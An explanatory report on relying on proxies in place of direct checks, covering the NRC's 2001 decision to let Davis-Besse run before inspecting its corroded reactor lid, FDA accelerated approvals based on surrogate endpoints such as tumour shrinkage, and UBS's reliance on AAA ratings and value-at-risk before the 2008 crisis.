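In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why waiting would be safe. Workers can inspect the nozzles only when the reactor is shut down. Operators planned to meet the deadline at all but two of the reactors the NRC considered highly susceptible to cracking. The operator of one, D.C. Cook unit 2, offered to inspect it in mid-January. FirstEnergy wanted to inspect the other, Davis-Besse, in April 2002, during a refuelling shutdown that it had already scheduled to start on 31 March.

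The NRC's staff had good reason to expect a leak in a part of the reactor where the plant's licence did not allow one. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so the staff used its guidance on licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse did not meet four of them, and they later decided that it probably did not meet the fifth.

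On 21 November NRC officials sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once before, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, to slow the cracking, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days.

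The plant shut down on schedule, and workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. On 7 March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside a cracked nozzle. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the lid would have held for another two to 13 months. By the time the plant restarted that year, the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling.

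### A calculation in place of an inspection

While the plant kept running, the NRC relied partly on a calculation of risk. Its staff estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a break would damage the core. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 18,500 a year. The staff treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year and arrived at about 1 in 200,000. (The extension lasted 47 days, closer to an eighth of a year, which would make it about 1 in 140,000.)

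Even this figure was high by the NRC's own standards. The annual risk was more than five times the increase the agency would normally reject in a licence change, and it roughly doubled the plant's ordinary risk of core damage. The seven-week risk was ten times the suggested limit for temporary exceptions to a plant's operating rules. NRC officials told GAO that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants and that this one would not last long. One official said he ignored the number, while others said they had relied on it heavily.

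More seriously, the calculation covered only cracks running around a nozzle, because the staff assumed that water from any other leak would turn to steam and leave dry crystals. An internal NRC memo from 1994 had said that a leak could corrode the lid, but estimated that the corrosion would take six to nine years or more to threaten it. The staff also gave no range of uncertainty for the calculation. GAO's consultants thought that an honest range would have been too wide for the result to be much use.

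The staff allowed for poor inspections by giving FirstEnergy credit only for its 1996 inspection, so the calculation included the possibility that cracks had grown unseen since then. But boric acid on the lid had obscured several nozzles in later inspections, and the acid itself was a possible sign of a leak. FirstEnergy blamed it on leaking joints above the lid, and the calculation did not account for the acid.

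FirstEnergy's description of the lid was also unreliable. An NRC task force later compared the company's autumn 2001 answers with its own findings at the plant. GAO agreed with the task force that some answers may have been inconsistent with the evidence. These included answers about acid found in 1998 and 2000, the results of earlier nozzle inspections and how much of the lid inspectors could see. Inspectors had to look through 18 openings, each five inches by seven. During the 2000 refuelling, workers left some acid in place because the restart schedule limited their time, yet company documents recorded the cleaning as done. GAO did not judge FirstEnergy's conduct, which the NRC and the Justice Department were still investigating.

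The NRC could have learned more by asking. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid to an NRC inspector stationed at the plant. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them important and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid. According to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), NRC managers later accepted that their oversight of the 2000 refuelling showed an institutional failure.

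There were other signs of a leak. Workers cleaned acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before, and the company came to treat this as routine maintenance. Unexplained water loss had risen from 0.06 gallons a minute or less to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC did not pursue it because it was well under the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the cavity was only about 0.025 gallons a minute. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company told the NRC that the warning signs "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

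### What the later analysis found

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) recalculated the risk using what investigators had learned. It also covered two faults discovered during the long shutdown. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects spilled water for reuse in an emergency, and the high-pressure pumps could have failed if that water contained fibres. The pump fault and some of the sump problems dated from the plant's construction.

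| Calculation | Dangers included | Period | Added chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Nozzle breaking off | 7 weeks | 5 in a million |
| 2005 | Nozzle breaking off | 6 weeks | 6 in a million |
| 2005 | Nozzle breaking off | 1 year | 50 in a million |
| 2005 | Nozzle breaking off, corroded lid | 1 year | 600 in a million |
| 2005 | Nozzle breaking off, corroded lid, faulty sump and pumps | 1 year | 6,000 in a million |

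The first two figures nearly match, so the staff had estimated the danger they considered reasonably well. Including the corrosion multiplied the annual risk by 12, and including the faulty emergency equipment multiplied it by another 10. In the later model, the plant had about a one-in-five chance of losing coolant in the year before the shutdown, most likely through a small break in the lid. According to NRC (2004), only four events at US plants since 1979 had scored higher, including the Three Mile Island accident.

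The last two rows depend on expert judgements about how fast the cavity grew and how often a sump would clog. Varying those assumptions gave combined results from about 2,000 to 40,000 in a million. Even the lowest result is far above the estimate for a broken nozzle alone.

The main weakness of using a risk estimate instead of an inspection is that the estimate can include only the failures its makers thought of. A worker who clears the acid off a reactor lid to look for cracks will also see a hole. A more careful calculation of the chance that a nozzle would break off would have missed the cavity.

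### The regulator and its inspector general

In a December 2002 report, the NRC's own inspector general criticized the decision, writing that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also wrote that the NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The official who had forwarded the draft order told investigators that he never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis.

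Nine days later, the NRC's chairman replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the August request had allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running until 16 February. He added that the cracks workers found were within the range the staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion because nobody at the NRC had known about it. He described the draft order as a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to make its case.

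Meserve said that the NRC must establish a leak to close a plant for breaching the leakage rule, but not to close one because its safety is in doubt. The staff had drafted their order on the second ground. GAO nevertheless found a "Catch-22" in how the NRC had treated the leakage rule, because the agency wanted direct proof of a leak and only a shutdown could provide it. As on the night before the *Challenger* launch, the people who wanted to stop had to show that there was danger. If doubt about safety was enough to close the plant, the NRC needed to explain what had removed the doubt, but GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer enabled the plant to meet principles it had failed in September.

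The extra measures FirstEnergy offered were weak. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because running the reactor seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly affect a crack. The staff thought assigning an operator to emergency cooling would make a real difference, but then learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone who also had regular duties. Meserve conceded that the staff should have understood the measures better and recorded their reasons sooner, but said the misunderstanding was soon resolved and did not alter the risk assessment.

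GAO found nothing to support or refute the charge that money drove the decision, partly because nobody had documented the meeting at which the NRC decided. Its interviews qualify the claim of unanimity, since some staff had been uneasy about letting the plant run, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew, but it criticized how the agency had reached it.

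How much harm the extension did depends on how fast the cavity grew. FirstEnergy's first investigation concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years, in which case inspectors in December would have found much the same hole. But in 2007 the NRC learned of another analysis, which FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. According to that analysis, the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of the damage may have happened during the extension.

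### Why each delay looks cheap

Replacement electricity for a 42-day shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $23 million, or $550,000 a day, so a separate two-week shutdown for the inspection would have cost nearly $8 million in electricity alone. The NRC estimated in 2001 that seven more weeks of operation carried a 5-in-a-million chance of core damage. If core damage would cost $10 billion, the expected loss was $50,000, so waiting looked like an easy choice. At the average rate in the 2005 analysis, the expected loss over the same weeks was also nearly $8 million, and much of it would have fallen on people other than FirstEnergy.

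The same comparison would have supported waiting again in February. Without an inspection, nobody learns anything that would change the estimate much, so if a seven-week delay is acceptable, another seven weeks look acceptable too. Eight of these extensions would last more than a year. At Davis-Besse the delay was limited because the reactor would have had to stop for refuelling anyway.

The inspector general found that the NRC had chosen the 31 December deadline because it gave plants a practical amount of time, not because of any scientific analysis. NRC staff then had to explain why that date was any safer than 1 January, and they could not. When a danger grows slowly, no deadline can be shown to be much safer than the day after it. It would have been more useful to ask how long the plant could go without an inspection, counting from the last good one.

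By that measure the delay was much longer than seven weeks. FirstEnergy had spent a decade putting off a change to the structure around the lid that would have made inspection and cleaning easier. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that every other plant of this design had made it. The change was one of several checks and improvements that the company or the NRC postponed or dropped:

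| When | What they put off or dropped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | FirstEnergy cancelled the better access to the lid | Mainly cost |
| After 1997 | The NRC did not ask for closer nozzle inspections | It judged existing ones sufficient |
| 2000 | FirstEnergy left some acid on the lid | Restart schedule |
| 2000 | The NRC ended its inspections of plants' acid-corrosion programmes | Staff had rarely done them because of higher priorities |
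| Before the 2002 refuelling | FirstEnergy moved the better access, which it had revived and funded in 1998, to 2004 | Budget, and a new lid expected that year |
| November 2001 | The NRC let the nozzle inspection wait until February | Low calculated risk |

Each decision was easier to justify because other safeguards seemed to be in place. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that severe corrosion of a lid was unlikely because operators would detect a leaking nozzle first. That was reasonable as long as operators could see the nozzles and kept the lid clean. At Davis-Besse they could do neither properly, and nobody revised the conclusion.

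## Replacing the outcome with a faster measure: accelerated drug approval

Drug regulators accept a substitute measurement for years as a matter of policy, whereas at Davis-Besse a calculation replaced an inspection for seven weeks. To learn whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, researchers must wait for deaths, which can take many years, but they can see within months whether tumours have shrunk.

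Tumour shrinkage is a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Credit ratings and the benchmark scores that AI developers use to judge models are similar stand-ins.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for a valid surrogate. Once a patient's surrogate measurements are known, the treatment the patient received must tell you nothing more about the outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, gives the condition in symbols, which simplify to:

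*λ*(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which surviving patients die at time *t*, *S* is their surrogate measurements up to that time, and *Z* is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict death.

Suppose doctors test a drug on people who have had heart attacks. Within a year, 12 per cent of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die, compared with 4 per cent of those with few. The drug suppresses the extra beats. The table compares 1,000 patients on a placebo with 1,000 on the drug, under two assumptions about how the drug works.

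| | Placebo | Drug that only suppresses extra beats | Drug that also does hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with few extra beats | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Death rate with frequent extra beats | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Death rate with few extra beats | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Deaths | 88 | 56 | 106 |

The middle column meets Prentice's condition, because a patient with few extra beats runs the same risk with or without the drug. In the last column the drug improves the surrogate just as much, but 18 more patients die on it than on the placebo. Extra beats still predict death within each group, so a measure that predicts an outcome well can be a bad surrogate for it.

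The condition is hard to apply. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Checking it also requires the expensive trials of the real outcome that the surrogate was meant to avoid. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker can meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, so evidence from an old drug may not carry over to a new one.

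### Heart rhythm and HIV

The example resembles a real case. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack would improve survival. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, and assigned them at random to that drug or a placebo. In other words, the drugs had already passed the surrogate test in every participant. Researchers stopped giving two of them, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) lists the deaths over an average of ten months:

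| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In the trial, 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs died, against 3.5 per cent on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people.

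HIV drugs provide the best argument for surrogates. Doctors can see a drug's effect on viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, within weeks. The virus causes AIDS by multiplying, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the cause of the disease. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, may be only a sign of a damaged heart. US deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, as combinations of drugs that suppress the virus came into wide use. If approval had required trials that counted deaths, many patients would have died waiting for the drugs.

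### The bargain of 1992

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered *accelerated approval* since 1992. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* traces the programme to the HIV/AIDS crisis, but RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that more than 80 per cent of these approvals are now for cancer. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition that lacks good treatments if the drug improves a surrogate measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must also run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

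The "reasonably likely" standard is much weaker than Prentice's condition, and the confirmatory trial is supposed to make up the difference. But accelerated approval changes what a delay costs the company. Suppose a drug would bring in $1 million a week and has a one-in-four chance of failing its trial. Before approval, each week the trial takes costs the company a week's sales. After approval, each extra year the trial takes preserves an average of $13 million in sales that a failure would have ended. The company may still want good results to persuade doctors, but it no longer has to finish the trial before it can sell the drug.

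### How the second half slipped

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021 in its 2022 review, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials.

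Completed confirmatory trials often measured a surrogate again. *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined 93 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and May 2017. Confirmatory trials found longer survival for 20 per cent of them. Another 21 per cent showed improvement in a different surrogate, and 20 per cent in the same surrogate used for approval. Gyawali asked why the FDA required a second trial if the same surrogate was enough to confirm the first. The FDA had presented the programme as a success because only 5 per cent of confirmatory trials had failed. Professors at the University of Pennsylvania replied that the agency was judging itself by another surrogate, the failure rate, which it could alter.

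*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed, for more than five years, 46 cancer uses granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown improved survival or quality of life for 20 of them and had not for 19, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without evidence that they improved survival or quality of life. Of all 48 conversions of accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2023, 19 relied on survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies) and seven on tumour shrinkage. One was granted despite a negative trial.

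The 19 of 46 drugs without a proven benefit may still help patients. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival, and some patients may value delaying that growth. But the confirmatory trials were supposed to establish whether the drugs help.

Even the clearest failures also stayed on sale for some time. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) found 18 cancer uses whose trials had failed (16) or never finished (2). Companies withdrew 11 and the FDA revoked one, with a median delay of 1.6 years after the trial's failure. The other six stayed on the label. One was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It improved neither overall survival nor quality of life, but the FDA gave it regular approval because it lengthened progression-free survival.

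In April 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether to keep the approvals for six drug uses whose confirmatory trials had failed. They voted to keep four until another trial was complete. The advisers may have had good medical reasons, but a confirmatory trial is a weak check if a failure leads to a request for another trial.

### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of 463 women had found fewer births before 37 weeks of pregnancy. The agency treated this as a sign that newborns would be healthier and required a second trial to confirm the benefit.

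*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the results came in 2019, three years late. Among 1,708 women, 23.1 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, against 21.9 per cent of those on the placebo. Newborns had serious problems at nearly the same rate in both groups, 5.4 and 5.2 per cent. Unlike the drugs in CAST, Makena had failed to improve even the surrogate, so the first trial had been misleading about the outcome it measured. A second trial before approval would probably have shown this.

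FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company, later bought by Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing. Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. Some specialists agreed, warning that withdrawal would leave vulnerable women with no approved treatment and pointing out that the second trial had included far fewer Black women (RAPS, 2020). FDA staff looked for a benefit among higher-risk groups in both trials and found no good evidence of one, according to *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023). At the October 2022 hearing, the advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not shown a benefit to newborns.

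Makena left the market in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data, because companies had always withdrawn such drugs themselves. The agency had revoked one use of bevacizumab, but that drug stayed on sale for other uses. Makena was on the market for 12 years, about seven of them after its confirmatory trial was due. More than 310,000 women received it, at $855 per weekly shot, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*.

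### Aduhelm

The FDA turned to a surrogate in its review of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, after seeing results on the outcome. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis indicated that they were unlikely to show a benefit. A later examination of the data showed that patients on the drug had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the following year, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). They also wrote a joint briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, although the agency's statisticians had doubts about the data. None of the advisers voted to recommend regular approval, and an internal FDA council also viewed it unfavourably in April 2021. Three weeks later, the agency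 told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. It granted this in June on the basis that Aduhelm reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year.

Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, defended the decision the same day in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. She wrote that the drug had convincingly reduced plaque in every study that measured it, that more than six million Americans had the disease, and that no new kind of treatment had appeared since 2003. She acknowledged that the data left the benefit uncertain, and said the agency could remove the drug from the market if a further trial failed.

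There was strong evidence that Aduhelm reduced plaque, but this was weak support for the FDA's inference that the drug was reasonably likely to slow decline. Plaque fell in both of Biogen's trials and decline slowed in only one, which gave reason to doubt that reducing plaque reliably slows decline. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial. Another antibody that clears plaque, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial reported in 2022, which suggests that the FDA's theory had some basis but does not show that Aduhelm worked.

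### The case for speed

Accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier than the ordinary route, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), and several of them clearly lengthened lives. Companies later withdraw 15 to 20 per cent of the drugs. Someone with a fatal disease may reasonably accept that risk rather than wait three years.

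Developers present evidence that the gains are large. An article in AJMC, a journal of managed care, credits the cancer programme with adding more than 250,000 years of life. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients did better on most of the drugs studied than on existing treatments. Most of its authors work for Genentech, a drug maker, and patients who get a new drug in ordinary care may differ from those who don't. Still, critics need to count the benefits of early access as well as the failures. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 Medicare patients used cancer drugs during the early-access period. Four in five took them for uses that later won regular approval, and about one in six for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew. The share taking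 them for uses later withdrawn had risen to about a quarter by 2020.

Critics mostly object to late confirmatory trials. In an invented example, 10,000 patients a year take a new drug that has an even chance of working. If it works, each gains three months of life, and if it doesn't, each loses one month to side effects. Selling the drug three years early then gains an average of 2,500 years of life. But for every year that the confirmatory trial runs late, patients lose about 420 years of life on average, because the drug stays on sale even if it doesn't work. A trial that finishes six years late cancels the gain, so someone can favour early sale and still regard a late trial as a serious harm.

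### The 2022 law and after

More than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trials, or even settled the design, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. An early start matters because patients have less reason to risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and speeds up withdrawal of approval.

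Under the law, the FDA "may" require this, and Pink Sheet's *A Greater Power* quotes a specialist who thinks the wording mainly confirms the flexibility the agency already had. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, non-binding definition of "underway". Under that definition, the trial must have started enrolling, its completion date must be realistic, and the company's progress must make timely completion likely (OncLive, 2025).

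Experts disagree about how much this would have changed the Makena case. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor of medicine, told Craven that the reforms made such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar, expected little change, because the FDA had accepted weak evidence out of a wish to help patients and could do so again.

Later events give some support to Aaron. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reported concerns about three of the 24 approvals it reviewed. The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its reviewers, its outside advisers or both. The inspector general asked the agency to define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation closed in May 2026 without action.

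Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals, granted outside the accelerated pathway, that also relied on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Robert Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that the number of studies per new drug approved fell steadily from 2016 to 2024, and that the most common number since 2017 has been one.

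The FDA can also order a follow-up study after regular approval, and those studies run late too. In 2021 the agency approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of its own experts, and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025, when the drug had been on sale for about four years, the study had enrolled 21 (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the dangers the study was supposed to measure. In April 2026 the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval.

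## Relying on ratings and unchallenged models: banks before 2008

Credit ratings, like tumour shrinkage, are a quick substitute for an outcome that takes longer to observe. Before 2008, some of the world's largest banks relied on ratings instead of analysing their own holdings, and fed the ratings into risk models that few people questioned. The Swiss bank UBS lost far more than most of its competitors.

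### What it takes to check a model

A bank uses a model, a set of formulas that turns data and assumptions into a forecast, to estimate in advance what its investments would be worth in a bad year. *Model validation* means checking whether a model suits its purpose. Validators ask whether the assumptions fit the thing modelled, whether the data include bad times, whether the code calculates correctly and whether earlier forecasts came true. If the imaginary valve factory now makes brass valves but its engineers still predict bursting pressures with a formula based on tests of steel ones, a validator should notice the mismatch.

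Noticing a problem achieves little if the factory can ignore it. *Effective challenge* is critical review of a model by competent people who have the independence and standing to force changes. US bank regulators made the term standard in guidance they issued in 2011 and replaced in 2026. A validator who works for the sales manager may clearly report a problem with the brass but be unable to stop the valves from shipping.

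### How a safe slice becomes dangerous

Banks buy thousands of home loans, pool them and sell slices of bonds that are paid from the borrowers' monthly payments. The bottom slice takes the first losses and earns the most interest, and the top slice loses money only after the slices below it are wiped out. A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) is built the same way from a pool of such bonds instead of loans. Its highest slice, the *super senior*, ranks above the other slices rated AAA, the best grade. Many CDOs of the mid-2000s held bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

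Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds of $1 million each. Every bond has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. The lower slices absorb the first $40 million of losses and the super senior slice covers the other $60 million, so the super senior loses money only if at least 41 bonds default. On average, five bonds default. If defaults are independent, the chance of 41 or more is less than one in a trillion trillion.

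Mortgage bonds do not default independently, because one housing slump can hit all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance of a slump. The table keeps the average at five defaults but divides them differently between ordinary times and a slump. The correlation is 0 if one bond's default is unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always default together.

| Chance that a bond defaults in ordinary times | Chance that it defaults in a slump | Correlation between bonds | Chance that the super senior loses money | Average super senior loss in a slump |
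|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | under 1 in a trillion trillion | none |
| 4% | 24% | 0.04 | 1 in 160,000 | almost none |
| 3% | 43% | 0.16 | 1 in 29 | $4 million |
| 2% | 62% | 0.36 | 1 in 20 | $22 million |

An analyst who studied the bonds one at a time would find the same 5 per cent risk in every row. An analyst who looked only at recent good years would prefer the pool in the last row, since just two of its bonds default in ordinary times. Correlation leaves the pool's average loss at $5 million but moves part of it from the lower slices to the top one, whose owners thought they were safe.

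A company's AAA bond differs from a super senior because its risk comes mostly from that company's own problems. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), in which regulators from five countries compared 11 large banks and securities firms, drew this distinction and found that some of the firms had ignored it. Those firms estimated the risk of super seniors, which rarely traded, from the calm price history of AAA company bonds.

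### What value-at-risk measures

Most of these firms relied heavily on *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 per cent level, its owner should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more, and it can even be zero for a position that would do badly in a slump. For example, the super senior in the table's third row has a 95 per cent VaR of zero over the life of the CDO, because its chance of losing anything is below 5 per cent.

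VaR also depends on past prices. UBS based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the bank's own inquiry. When firms in the supervisors' comparison recalculated VaR with newer data, the increases ranged from 10 per cent to at least 200 per cent. Losses should exceed a 99 per cent VaR less than once a quarter on average, but the firms each reported between two and 16 such losses in the third quarter of 2007.

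### Fifty billion dollars that hardly registered

UBS wanted its investment bank to catch up with rivals, above all in trading and packaging debt. Its inquiry found that the aim was to climb the league tables, the industry's rankings, according to an article in CFO magazine. A New York desk that never had more than about 40 people made the bank's collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

Investors did not much want the super seniors, which paid very little interest, so the desk kept them. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of the regulator's investigation of the bank. Towards the end of the boom, the trade in CDOs depended on banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup keeping the slices nobody else wanted, and a desk that refused them would have had to stop production.

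Keeping the slices also seemed profitable. UBS lent money to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with it, so the desk earned the difference between the interest on the slices and the low interest it paid UBS. The difference was small, which gave the desk a reason to hold many slices.

UBS had several checks that should have exposed the danger, but the AAA rating made most of them ineffective. Because of the rating, the bank's risk system treated the hedged positions as adding nothing to value at risk (VaR), so they dropped out of key internal reports. A limit on the dollar amount would have worked without a model, but most business lines had no such limit.

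The hedges, contracts that would pay out if a slice lost value, covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of loss on many super seniors. For the slice in the table's last row, such a hedge would pay between $1.2 million and $2.4 million towards a loss of $22 million. UBS could have insured the whole amount, but tended to choose cheaper partial hedges. For some other trades it bought fuller cover from specialist insurers, but did not allow for insurers of CDOs becoming less able to pay just as CDOs fell in value.

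Managers then received the figures net of hedges. If the desk held $1 billion of super seniors and had protection on the first $40 million of loss, the report to senior management showed no position. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that it was practically impossible for the people in charge of risk to see how much the bank had at stake.

UBS staff reviewed CDOs and their hedges one transaction at a time, and began reviewing a partial hedge only when the bank already held the super senior slice it was meant to protect. The regulator thought this might have made approval of the slice "a kind of 'fait accompli'". Rejecting the hedge then would have left the bank with the same slice and less protection. In mid-2007 UBS was preparing a fuller review of the whole line of business, and the regulator thought an earlier one might have led to a ceiling.

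Stress tests were the last chance to spot the danger, since they estimate what would happen in conditions worse than the recent past. They were also the main risk tool of the UBS group's top executives. UBS considered harsher parameters that might have covered the collapse, but rejected them as unrealistic. The shocks that followed were far greater than any in its tests.

People inside the bank did raise doubts. Senior managers asked about the American housing market in September 2006, and the investment bankers assured them that all was well. Internal auditors told a risk committee that a super senior could lose its protection quickly in a falling market. The committee asked for a thorough analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the analysis arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's own researchers gave investors a talk called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", although even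 they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. In the second quarter of 2007 the desk was still adding super seniors, and its managers were considering asking for higher limits. The chairman and chief executive got their first full view of the bank's subprime holdings on 6 August.

By mid-2008 UBS had written down about $42.8 billion. Super seniors accounted for $21.7 billion of that, about 43% of the $50 billion. Much of the rest came from an internal hedge fund and other AAA securities, including some bought as a reserve of easily sold assets. The write-downs reflect more than just expected defaults, because they measure falls in market value and frightened buyers had left the market in 2008. But UBS had also assumed that it could sell the super seniors at short notice.

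### Pressure without bad faith

UBS employed risk controllers to question the traders. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that they faced daily pressure for quick decisions in the business's favour, and frustration whenever they refused or took their time. This appeared to create a tendency to carry out risk control and valuation "as speedily and sparingly as possible". The Commission said this may have weakened the checks, but it did not try to measure how much of the loss followed from it.

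It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The strongest support for this is that the desk bought more in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for permission to buy more still, which people who expected a collapse would hardly have done. Rupert Jolley, the UBS managing director who led the internal inquiry, told CFO magazine, "The culture of the bank was to rely upon each other's word."

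The regulator's finding has limits, since the regulator relied partly on an inquiry by UBS's own lawyers and conceded that supervisors too had failed to see the danger in time. The regulator also held that the bank had broken the legal requirement of proper business conduct, and good faith did not excuse it. Sincere belief is hard to separate from self-interest here, because the bank paid staff for short-term profits, which gave anyone who doubted the AAA rating a personal reason to dismiss the doubt.

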